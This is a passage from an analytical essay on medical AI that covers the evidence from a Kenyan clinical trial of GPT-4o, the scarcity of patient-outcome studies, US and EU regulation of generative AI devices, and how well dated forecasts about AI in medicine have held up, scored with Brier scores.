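| Prescribing without a doctor's visit | Supervised routine use, recently begun for acne | No results yet for acne | No results yet for acne |

Discharge summaries would be a good place to look for a benefit to patients, because returning to hospital is much more common than treatment failure in Kenyan primary care. Suppose that 15% of patients return within a month and better summaries could cut that rate by a tenth, to 13.5%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 17,000 patients, before allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital. Detecting the same relative reduction from a rate of 2% would take about 146,000.

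### Trials of models that have already been replaced

Penda chose GPT-4o early in 2025 because it was capable and answered quickly, before OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1 and o3 were available. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. By then, researchers were testing models several generations newer on cases. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

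A better model would probably catch some problems that GPT-4o missed. The trial can't show how many, because its safety review covered only cases where GPT-4o had raised a red alert. Njeri found the recommendations useful about half the time. Newer models may also give fewer unhelpful warnings, which could make officers more willing to act on the rest.

Other findings depend less on the model. The reviewers already approved of 92% of the advice that came with red alerts, which left limited room for improvement. Most officers still did not follow that advice fully. Mild infections also rarely lead to failure, whichever model is used, so any tool could prevent only a small number of failures. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well a current model would perform, but better evidence about the obstacles it would meet in a clinic.

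Researchers can shorten the delay without repeating the whole trial each time. Penda's software can already run silently, so a clinic could send live records to a new model and compare its alerts with the old model's before officers see any of them. Agweyu and colleagues also plan to release the records and model outputs from the 2,000 visits their experts reviewed. Anyone could then test a current model on them, although this would be only a case test.

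Another option is to keep assigning officers at random while the clinic updates the model. The result would no longer describe a single version, but it would be more relevant to a clinic deciding whether to use such a tool and keep it up to date. The trial could also run long enough to include enough patients to study rare outcomes.

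## How expectations shift the priorities of safety work

Safety work on medical AI includes testing systems before use, setting rules for them and watching for harm afterwards. The people who do this work have limited time and money, so high expectations could change which problems they work on. If they neglect a problem, that alone doesn't show that expectations are the cause, because there may be a more ordinary reason, such as cost.

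### Accuracy on cases and effects on patients

Critics often complain that researchers focus on accuracy on test cases rather than on what happens to patients. If hype is responsible, the share of studies that follow patients should fall as expectations rise. It should also be lower for a heavily promoted technology than for a similar one with less publicity.

Of the 4,609 studies of language models that Chen and colleagues counted, only 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of the studies had sample sizes below 30. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies, of which 95.4% measured accuracy and 4.6% considered readiness for deployment. In that review, 5% of studies used data from real patient care, compared with 23% in Chen and colleagues' count. The reviews may have selected studies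 differently, but the comparison does not suggest that researchers moved away from real patients' data as enthusiasm grew.

Timing explains part of the shortage of trials. Suppose that the number of studies researchers start doubles every year, and that a trial takes two years longer than a case test to reach print. Trials published this year would then have begun two years before the case tests published this year, when researchers were starting a quarter as many studies. If trials made up 0.4% of published studies, they would make up about 1.6% of studies begun. *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports five published trials and 22 still under way, which fits this explanation. But 1.6% is still small, and cost probably accounts for much of the remaining shortage. MYCIN's builders also relied on case tests, at a time when far less money depended on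 the results.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked more closely at the 789 studies in Chen and colleagues' collection that dealt at least nominally with treatment. In 702 of them, researchers judged the models against guidelines or human opinion. Kaul and Khurshid thought 180 could serve as reusable tests of treatment decisions, and 16 of those used real patients' outcomes. They present this as 16 out of 4,609 studies, which is a little unfair because most of those studies had nothing to do with treatment. A fairer figure is 16 out of 180, or 9%, which is still low.

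One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples shows why the choice of answer key matters. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. She was taking diltiazem, which can cause such swelling, and furosemide to treat it. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. Given the same case, OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs, and described its plan as "guideline-directed". That plan could have scored well on a test that rewarded agreement with guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

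A re-examination of OpenAI's comparison between doctors and the language model that marks HealthBench answers found that the model and two doctors all agreed in 66% of 5,105 judgements of whether an answer was factually correct. HealthBench has no independent answer key, so even if every unanimous judgement was right, the model's accuracy as a marker could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. The bottom of that range is implausible, since the model would have to be wrong whenever either doctor disagreed with it, but the data do not rule it out.

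Kaul and Khurshid explain this without blaming hype. They point out that text is much easier to get than long-term patient records, and that AI researchers in other fields already treat human judgement as the right answer. They suggest having models predict the results of randomised trials that have already finished. This would put no patient at risk, but researchers would have to make sure the models had not already been exposed to the results.

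A program can also accurately predict the wrong thing. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) describes a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, so the program underestimated the needs of Black patients. Predicting need instead would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A higher accuracy score for predicting costs would not have revealed the problem.

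### Narrow approvals and broad promotion

Regulators clear a medical device for an *intended use*, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans, but its maker may describe it much more broadly to customers and investors. To test whether hype widens this gap, researchers would have to compare advertisements with the cleared uses and check whether the broadest claims had the weakest evidence.

The best-known reviews of US clearances looked only at the evidence. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found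 no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, and randomised trials for only 22. Makers may have given the FDA more evidence than they published, but a hospital choosing a product can use only what is public.

The gap in trial evidence predates the hype about AI. Most AI devices reach the US market by a route that dates from 1976, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and seldom has to run a trial. The AI boom has sent many more products down this route, and some of their makers advertise them far more ambitiously than makers of simpler devices, such as thermometers, would.

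General chatbots have not been cleared for any medical use. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Yet OpenAI estimates that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health.

### Rules for open-ended models

A US law of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from the rules on medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the four conditions:

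- The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's details or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. It now normally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined that phrase. Software that calls for an immediate response or predicts how a patient will respond to treatment still counts as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency's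 device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

An open-ended model fits these conditions badly. In one afternoon, a doctor may ask the same model to summarise a guideline, interpret a photograph of a rash, and decide whether a patient with chest pain needs treatment at once. The guideline summary looks exempt, but the other two tasks do not, because one involves an image and the other is urgent. A patient can also ask the model about chest pain. The maker can reply that it did not intend the model for any of these uses specifically. The condition about reviewing the basis for an answer is also hard to apply, because a language model can write a convincing justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

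In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the agency proposes to base its requirements on how serious a wrong output would be and how independently the device acts. Makers would have to pass a "competency assessment" modelled on physicians' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. They might also have to monitor the foundation model their product uses, which another company may change. That model's developer could file information about it with the FDA, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

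The comparison with physicians makes sense only if the clinical part of the AI's assessment is demanding. Kaul and Khurshid point out that American doctors typically spend as long in supervised hospital training as they did in medical school. A set of benchmarks and a brief clinical check would reproduce the examinations physicians take but little of their training.

The discussion paper is not yet guidance, as Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and it has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Doctors' and hospitals' groups want developers held responsible for how generative AI devices perform, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports weighing autonomy against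 consequences but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Both sides have something to gain, since doctors would carry less liability and companies would face fewer requirements.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it counts promotional statements as evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosis therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving diagnosis out of the instructions. American regulators can also consider advertising. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and inform companies that build on them since August 2025. Makers of high-risk systems, including AI devices that need an outside assessor's approval, will have heavier duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties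 for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. A month later it proposed moving devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply directly.

Neither group of duties fits the case of a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot about a patient, because the developer has documented a general model and no company has claimed a medical purpose for it.

### Pressure to move quickly

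A company or government that expects great benefits from a product will see every month of testing as a loss. Evidence that this view shortens testing could come from dated records of how long makers tested similar products as expectations rose, or from internal documents showing that managers cut a test to launch sooner.

The FDA (2026) used the language of urgency when it announced the discussion paper, citing the Trump administration's aim to "accelerate the delivery of innovative medical products to market". National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the January changes to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The day after making those changes, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

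But withdrawing guidance does not repeal the law behind it, and none of these sources measured whether companies now test less. There was also a reasonable case for revising the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' argument that the 2022 version imposed conditions that were not in the law.

Hospital staff describe feeling rushed. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026), clinical leaders at major US health systems said that spending on AI was outpacing strategic discipline. Their opinions are worth hearing because they would have to deal with the consequences, but the opinions don't show how much testing a hospital skipped.

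### Monitoring after the excitement

Monitoring a system for years is expensive and brings little publicity, so hospitals may cut it when enthusiasm for medical AI fades. To test this, researchers would need hospitals' monitoring budgets from before and after enthusiasm fell.

The best-known recent warning is *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a June 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine by Estiri, a medical AI researcher. Estiri expects a market correction and thinks hospitals are unprepared for it. Few can say how badly a system would have to perform before they reassessed it, and almost none have decided who is accountable when it fails.

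As a sign of the correction, Estiri cites a drop in Series B funding rounds, in which a young company has to show that it can grow beyond pilot projects. Digital health companies completed 30 in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 60 in each of the previous four years. At that pace, 2025 would have ended with about 40, a fall of at least a third. Several of Estiri's other figures come from consultancies and describe business in general.

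Estiri mainly worries that spending on AI that does not improve patients' outcomes takes money from treatments that would. This view is too strict, because Estiri accepts that software for writing clinical notes saves clinicians about 20 minutes a day and reduces burnout, and they could spend some of that time with patients. A hospital that rejected the software might not have spent the money on treatment anyway.

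The commentary contains no monitoring budgets, and it describes weak monitoring while enthusiasm was still high. This suggests that many hospitals never funded monitoring, rather than funding it and cutting it later. Monitoring can also weaken without any cut, as when staff at the Brussels hospital reported fewer problems once their assistant had become routine. MYCIN is closer to the proposed pattern, because its knowledge soon went out of date after its builders moved on. Nobody was treating patients with it by then, whereas a hospital could easily keep using a sepsis alarm after the vendor had lost interest.

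### Famous fears and ordinary failures

Frightening stories about AI are expectations too, and they could draw attention away from missed alarms, omissions and over-reliance. If they do, we would expect work on these ordinary failures to shrink as the stories spread, or at least to lag behind the harm the failures cause.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates safety problems, ranks ten dangers from health technology each year. AI came fifth on the 2024 list, under the heading of insufficient governance, and first on the 2025 list (Wicklund 2024, *AI Tagged as the Top Tech Hazard of 2025*). Misuse of AI chatbots came first on the 2026 list (ECRI, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*).

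ECRI describes an ordinary danger, in which people believe a confident answer that is wrong. It asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode used in electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said yes, and following its advice could have burned the patient. The other nine hazards on the list include misconnected tubes, inadequate cleaning instructions and poor-quality water for sterilising instruments. The list is evidence against crowding out, at least among professionals who study medical accidents.

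However, the rankings do not measure harm. ECRI's staff nominate hazards using their own expertise, according to Advisory Board's *The 10 biggest health technology hazards, according to ECRI* (2026). For the 2026 list, they tested only general chatbots, not products built for medicine, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI (2026) did not expand its problem reporting network to capture AI errors specifically until August, after AI had topped two lists. AI's rise in the rankings may reflect growing danger, growing publicity or both.

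Over-reliance is hard to monitor because many hospitals treat a human reviewer as the safeguard. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, questioned this practice in November 2026. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that software has read, but a brief glance doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a system, who has the authority to switch it off.

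For each period, the table lists the danger people discussed most and the failure researchers documented best. Nobody has counted the discussions, so the second column is a judgement.

| Period | Danger most discussed | Failure most documented | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1970s to mid-1980s | Computers taking over doctors' judgement | Doctors did not use the programs | Timing consultations on a ward early in development |
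| Commercial diagnostic programs, mid-1980s to 1990s | Doctors handing the diagnosis to an "oracle" | Long lists with few relevant suggestions | Running the program on consecutive patients |
| Image reading and risk prediction, 2010s onward | Software replacing radiologists | False alarms and missed cases at new hospitals | Silent running at each hospital |
| Foundation models, 2021 onward | Chatbots giving confident false answers | Wrong or incomplete answers, and good advice that people did not follow | Checking outputs against records, and trials with the people who will use the system |

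In the first three periods, people worried mainly that the software would work too well, but the documented problem was that it worked badly or not at all in practice. Fears about foundation models match the record better. Busch and colleagues' review of 89 studies, also summarised in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found that 88% of the studies reported incomplete or incorrect answers.

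### What high expectations pay for

High expectations also bring money and scrutiny to safety work. Schabacker says that the FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. This contract and the 500 comments on a discussion paper would probably not exist if people expected little of the technology. OpenAI, which has a large stake in those expectations, paid for the first study of the Kenyan tool.

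When well-known fears take up a larger share of a safety budget, spending on ordinary failures falls only if the total budget grows too little to make up for it. Suppose a regulator spends $10 million a year on AI safety, 60% of it on ordinary failures. If publicity triples the budget but halves that share, spending on ordinary failures still rises from $6 million to $9 million. With the share halved, that spending would fall only if the budget less than doubled. Expert time is a tighter limit, because a regulator can't triple the number of people who know how to run a clinical trial as quickly as it can triple a budget.

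Regulators can reasonably consider future capabilities when capabilities arrive quickly. The FDA's discussion paper includes questions about agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves, even though no regulated device uses generative AI yet. Utah already lets AI programs prescribe, so the questions are not premature. A regulator that waited for a documented failure might finish its rules after companies had replaced the models involved.

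Too much fear also does harm. Rudzicz gives the example of people with diabetes who have no access to a specialist and could have had their eyes screened by software.

### Cause or coincidence

These counts show that high expectations and thin evidence occur together, but none of them measured hype. Cheap case tests, slow trials and a 1976 law could have produced the thin evidence on their own. For monitoring budgets and crowding out, the evidence does not yet show a clear pattern.

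Testing may also shape expectations. Rudzicz hypothesizes that hype and fear are both "downstream symptoms" of mistakes such as taking a benchmark score for performance in a clinic. On this view, weak tests first inflate hopes, and a disappointing pilot then turns those hopes into fear. This is compatible with the promise-requirement cycle, in which a good score also strengthens the promise.

Individual cases come closer to showing that promises change priorities. Andrew Norden's slides suggest that IBM's wish to keep up its promises about Watson for Oncology affected how it tested the program, and that at least one hospital that bought it cared more about publicity than usefulness. But reporters investigated Watson because IBM had promoted it heavily, so the case can't show how common such effects are.

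A comparison between medical specialties would be more informative. Researchers could measure the publicity about AI in each specialty every year, then see whether the share of studies that followed patients fell most where publicity had risen most. They would need to count trials by start date, to remove the delay before publication, and compare them with drug trials in the same specialty, in case all research there was changing. If the share was equally low in specialties with little publicity, cost would be a better explanation than publicity.

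## How well forecasts about medical AI have done

Some forecasts include a date, so people can check them once it has passed. Forecasters seldom revisit their own, but William Schwartz, the Tufts physician who wrote in 1970 about computers and doctors' work, returned to his 17 years later.

### A forecast for the year 2000

In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), Schwartz expected computing to add to doctors' intellectual work and sometimes largely replace it. He expected computers to have an entirely new role by 2000 as "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect", in the words of *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 review he wrote with Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits. The three wrote that it "still seems possible" that programs able to help doctors greatly would be available by 2000 if research continued, but they thought it "highly unlikely" that this would happen much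 sooner.

The forecast "highly unlikely" could be tested, because a good program in 1992 would have proved it wrong, and it held up. "Still seems possible" was too weak to be proved wrong. The goal had also become easier. In 1970 Schwartz expected computers to have a new role in medicine, while the 1987 review considered only whether useful programs would be available. A program can be available for years without many doctors using it.

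By 2000, doctors could buy diagnostic programs, but none was in wide use. Computers had done better at narrower jobs. Hunt and colleagues found in 1998 that computer advice on drug doses improved doctors' performance in nine of 15 trials. Only 14 trials of any kind of computer advice had measured patients' results, and six of them found a benefit. Only three of the other eight were large enough to have a good chance of detecting an important benefit. US regulators authorised five AI medical devices from 1995 to 2000, and 1,357 in total by December 2025, according to yearly counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

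Schwartz's 1970 forecast describes medicine today much better. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of doctors said they used AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023 (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). OpenEvidence reports that 40% of US physicians have adopted its tool. Schwartz was right about the direction but about 25 years too early. These figures don't measure whether patients are healthier, so a fair score also depends on whether he predicted that they would be.

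### Ability, adoption and benefit to patients

A forecast that AI will "transform diagnosis" can refer to three different events:

- Ability: a system can do the task at least as well as the people who do it now.
- Adoption: clinics use the system for that task.
- Patient benefit: patients do better because of it.

Adoption, better clinical decisions and better patient health do not always occur together. American clinics adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms although it brought no measurable benefit in practice. In a trial in Kenya, a language model improved clinicians' decisions without a clear benefit to patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites that trial and points out that hospitals have spent decades improving their scores on measures of good care, then found that some of those measures were only weakly related to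 patients' health.

The *Brier score* shows how much this matters. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − result)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster was 90% sure that AI would "overtake radiologists" within ten years. In September 2026 DAMO RADAR outscored most of the radiologists in its test. If a judge counts that as overtaking them, the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the judge instead requires software to have replaced radiologists in their jobs, which it has not, the forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists has the same ambiguity, though he gave no probability.

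The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 60% but says 95% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to their expected score. Forecasters often get more publicity by overstating their confidence, because newspapers are more likely to quote 95% than 60%.

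Forecasting the events separately also stops confidence in one from raising the estimates for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 90% chance of being able to do a task, a 50% chance that clinics will adopt it if it can, and a 40% chance that patients will benefit if clinics adopt it. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%.

### Scoring some dated forecasts

Two physicians, Jerrold Maxmen in 1976 and Stanley Lesse in 1981, predicted that doctors would disappear within 40 or 50 years, according to McConnell's *A 20–20 Vision* (1983), a lecture to hospital pharmacists. Computers and less highly trained "medics" would do most of the work. McConnell expected research to be the only one of hospital pharmacists' ten clinical functions to survive. He also told the audience that computers had already outperformed physicians on a wide range of illnesses. A year earlier, the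 diagnostic program INTERNIST-I had done slightly worse than hospital doctors, even on diseases it covered. *On the Prospects for a (Deep) Learning Health Care System* (2018) returned to Maxmen's forecast and described the "mass extinction of physicians" as still unlikely.

In *Predicting the Future*, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) forecast that machine learning algorithms for prognosis would come into use within five years. They expected software to displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists in "years, not decades", and diagnosis to improve more slowly, over the next decade.

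Ezekiel Emanuel made another forecast ten years later, with a research fellow and two people who have invested in AI or run companies that use it. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI working alone is likely to surpass doctors who use AI. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They disagree with Robert Wachter, a physician who expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter thinks radiology will eventually need fewer doctors, or the same number to read far more scans, but that this change will take several decades. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a forecast from the journal *Science* that AI agents will probably be commonplace in emergency medicine in ten years.

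None of these forecasters gave a numerical probability, so Brier scores cannot be calculated. The table instead describes what had happened by each forecast's due date, or by December 2026 if that date is later or unclear. The verdicts are judgements, and other readers might reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Forecast | Due | Ability | Adoption | Patient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1970: computers greatly extend doctors' intellect | 2000 | In narrow tasks | Reminders and dosing advice in some hospitals | Found in 6 of 14 trials |
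| Maxmen, 1976, reported by McConnell: computers and medics replace doctors | About 2025 | Strong on written cases, not in physical care | No | Did not arise |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016: algorithms for prognosis in use | 2021 | Varied greatly between hospitals | Yes | Unproven |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016: software displaces much of radiologists' work | "Years, not decades" | Yes, for some kinds of scan | As an aid, with little displacement | Unproven for deaths |
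| Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016: software improves diagnosis | 2026 | Yes, on written cases | Common for looking things up | Unproven |
| Emanuel and colleagues, 2026: AI alone ready for some workflows | 2030 | Yes, on many written cases | Begun, for a few prescriptions in Utah | Little evidence yet |
| Semafor, 2026: AI agents common in emergency medicine | 2036 | Ahead of two doctors on 76 real cases | Not yet | Unknown |
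| Wachter, 2026: fewer radiologists, or far more scans for each | Several decades | Growing | Number of radiologists still rising | Not forecast |

These forecasts are a selection, so the share that came true is not a success rate for the field. Medical AI has mostly gained the abilities forecast for it, though often late. Adoption has gone well where software helps doctors and badly where it was supposed to replace them. There is little evidence of benefit to patients for any forecast in the table. Some hospitals report fewer deaths with sepsis alarms, including a 17% fall at UC San Diego according to Stanford HAI, but other changes in care can also lower deaths.

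A forecast can also affect the event it describes. Wachter reports that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, because students thought the career was too risky. By 2024 the number choosing the field had nearly doubled. If fear of being replaced by AI reduced the supply of radiologists for a few years, it may have added slightly to the shortage that people now cite as evidence against the forecast.

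### Forecasts that were too cautious

Obermeyer and Emanuel gave three reasons why AI's progress in diagnosis would be slow. Experts did not agree on a reference standard for many diseases, much of the useful information was in written notes that algorithms could not easily use, and developers would have to build and validate a separate model for each diagnosis.

The first obstacle to building such software remains, as the arguments over how to define sepsis show. Language models largely removed the other two, because they can read notes and one model can discuss nearly any disease. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 could solve most of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s hard cases, a year before DAMO RADAR could read a whole abdominal scan. Obermeyer and Emanuel had expected image reading to come first because they reasonably assumed that the methods of 2016 would continue.

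In *The Price of Artificial Intelligence*, Coiera (2019) dismissed the idea that AI systems smarter than humans would soon run health care, and wrote that such general AI "does not appear anywhere near the horizon". Coiera was right that AI would not soon run health care, but within four years a general language model had passed a test in the style of a medical licensing exam, and within about six years such models matched or outperformed specialists on published cases. Coiera's forecast about adoption was better. It expected existing narrow AI to transform much of health care over two decades, partly through "digital scribes" that write notes from consultations. Scribes became the most widely adopted clinical AI of 2025, reaching 63% of hospitals that use Epic's records system, according to Stanford HAI. But today's scribes depend on language models, so the forecast came true partly through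 technology that Coiera did not expect.

Wachter's 2026 book says radiologists' jobs are safe for now, partly because image software is narrow and a company might spend more than $1 million on regulatory approval for each condition. DAMO RADAR, which appeared the same year, weakens the argument that narrowness will protect these jobs for decades, though the cost of approval remains an obstacle.

### How hype biases forecasts

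People who make forecasts often gain from being believed. Emanuel's co-author Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and another co-author, Neal Khosla, runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. The AMA, which represents doctors, has an interest on the other side. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Such interests don't make either side wrong. Buyers and investors are also prone to the certainty that MacKenzie's trough describes, even when they don't mean to mislead anyone, so outsiders can learn less from their confidence than from results.

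A forecast can also be meant to prompt action. Emanuel told Southwick that the 2026 essay was written partly to speed up planning for AI, and Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote it, called it a wake-up call. The essay may help hospitals prepare even if 2030 turns out to be too early.

Forecasts of every kind are hard to prove wrong when their wording is vague. According to epocrates, the essay concludes that AI alone "may" provide better care in the "near future", and that this "seems probable", but this sets no date by which the forecast would have failed. The forecast for 2030 has a date but doesn't specify how much AI would have to do. On its weakest reading it may already be true, since Utah lets software renew some prescriptions, while the strongest reading would require AI ready to handle much of hospitals' diagnosis and treatment without a doctor. An abstract from the 2000 Lindau Nobel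 Laureate Meetings forecast that drugs would be "prescribed, billed and delivered by a computer" in the coming century, so it can't be proved wrong before 2100.

Repetition can make a forecast sound bolder or more widely held. In 1991 a study of 331 patients with chest pain at a San Diego hospital concluded that a neural network "may be a valuable aid" to diagnosis. According to *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of news coverage, the *Wall Street Journal*'s headline about it said that a computer "brain" outperformed doctors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*, a 2019 study of British general practitioners, says that "many informaticians" expect algorithms to take over radiologists' work. The words it quotes in support, "years, not decades", come from a paper by Obermeyer and Emanuel, so counting the two papers as separate forecasts would count one opinion twice.

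After a famous forecast fails, hype can lead people to doubt later ones too much. People remember Watson for Oncology and the radiologists who kept their jobs, but few remember software that writes ECG reports or checks drug doses. Suppose five of ten forecasts come true, and a person remembers all five failures but only one success. Five of the six forecasts they remember failed, so they will put the chance that the next one fails at 83%, when the record supports 50%.

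### Whether past disappointments predict the next one

The best argument for expecting medical AI to disappoint is that a better model does not change who pays for care, who is liable for a mistake, or how many patients would have recovered anyway. These obstacles lie outside the software and have persisted through several generations of technology. Emanuel accepts much of this argument and told Southwick that regulators, insurers and courts have not settled the questions that widespread use would raise.

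But many old failures had causes that no longer exist, since language models don't need a special vocabulary or hand-written rules. The physician Vinay Prasad, who defends Emanuel's forecast as plausible, points out that AI is already proving mathematical results that no human had managed to prove. That is a good reason not to assume that AI's abilities will stop just below those of experts, though it doesn't show that AI can treat patients.

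Some recent disappointments also tested doctors using AI rather than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI was better, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The arithmetic is simple. If a system is right in a share *a* of cases, and a doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers, then

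combined accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

Suppose the doctor corrects 30% of the system's errors and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The doctor would then raise the accuracy of a system that is 90% accurate alone to 91.2%, but lower the accuracy of one that is 99% accurate to 97.3%.

But *s* could change, because doctors may learn to overrule a better system less often. The errors they do correct may also be the dangerous ones. The 2026 essay acknowledges that most of the studies behind it used simulated cases. One exception was a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients whose insulin was adjusted by a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is strong evidence for AI in one narrow task with a numerical target, but much weaker evidence about how it would do with a patient whose illness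 is undiagnosed.

Past disappointments are a poor guide to what present models can do, because forecasters who relied on old technical limits have recently underestimated progress. The disappointments are a better guide to whether patients will benefit, because the main obstacles to that remain. How well they predict adoption depends on the product. The slow uptake in the 1980s of programs that took extra time for doctors to use is weak evidence about AI scribes that save time, but stronger evidence about systems that would need new laws or payment rules.

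### How to word a forecast that can be checked

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems before publishing:

- Forecast ability, adoption and patient benefit separately.
- Name the task, the patients and the comparison. "Better than doctors" could mean doctors working alone, with a search engine or with the same AI.
- Give a date and a threshold, such as a number of hospitals or a reduction in deaths.
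- State a probability. "May" and "possible" fit almost any result.
- Say which evidence will settle the question, and what happens if nobody collects it. A missing trial is not a negative one.
- Publish any financial interest, and keep the original wording.

A forecaster could then split the forecast for 2030 into three, covering ability, adoption and patient benefit. The first would be that an AI system working alone makes fewer serious errors than doctors using AI, in a published comparison on at least 1,000 consecutive real patients. The second would be that at least ten US states allow software to diagnose a condition and prescribe for it without a clinician approving each case. The third would be that a randomised trial finds fewer deaths or hospital admissions with AI alone than with doctors using AI. The forecaster might reasonably give these probabilities of 70%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

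One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The forecaster has been overconfident if only four in ten do, and too cautious if nine in ten do.
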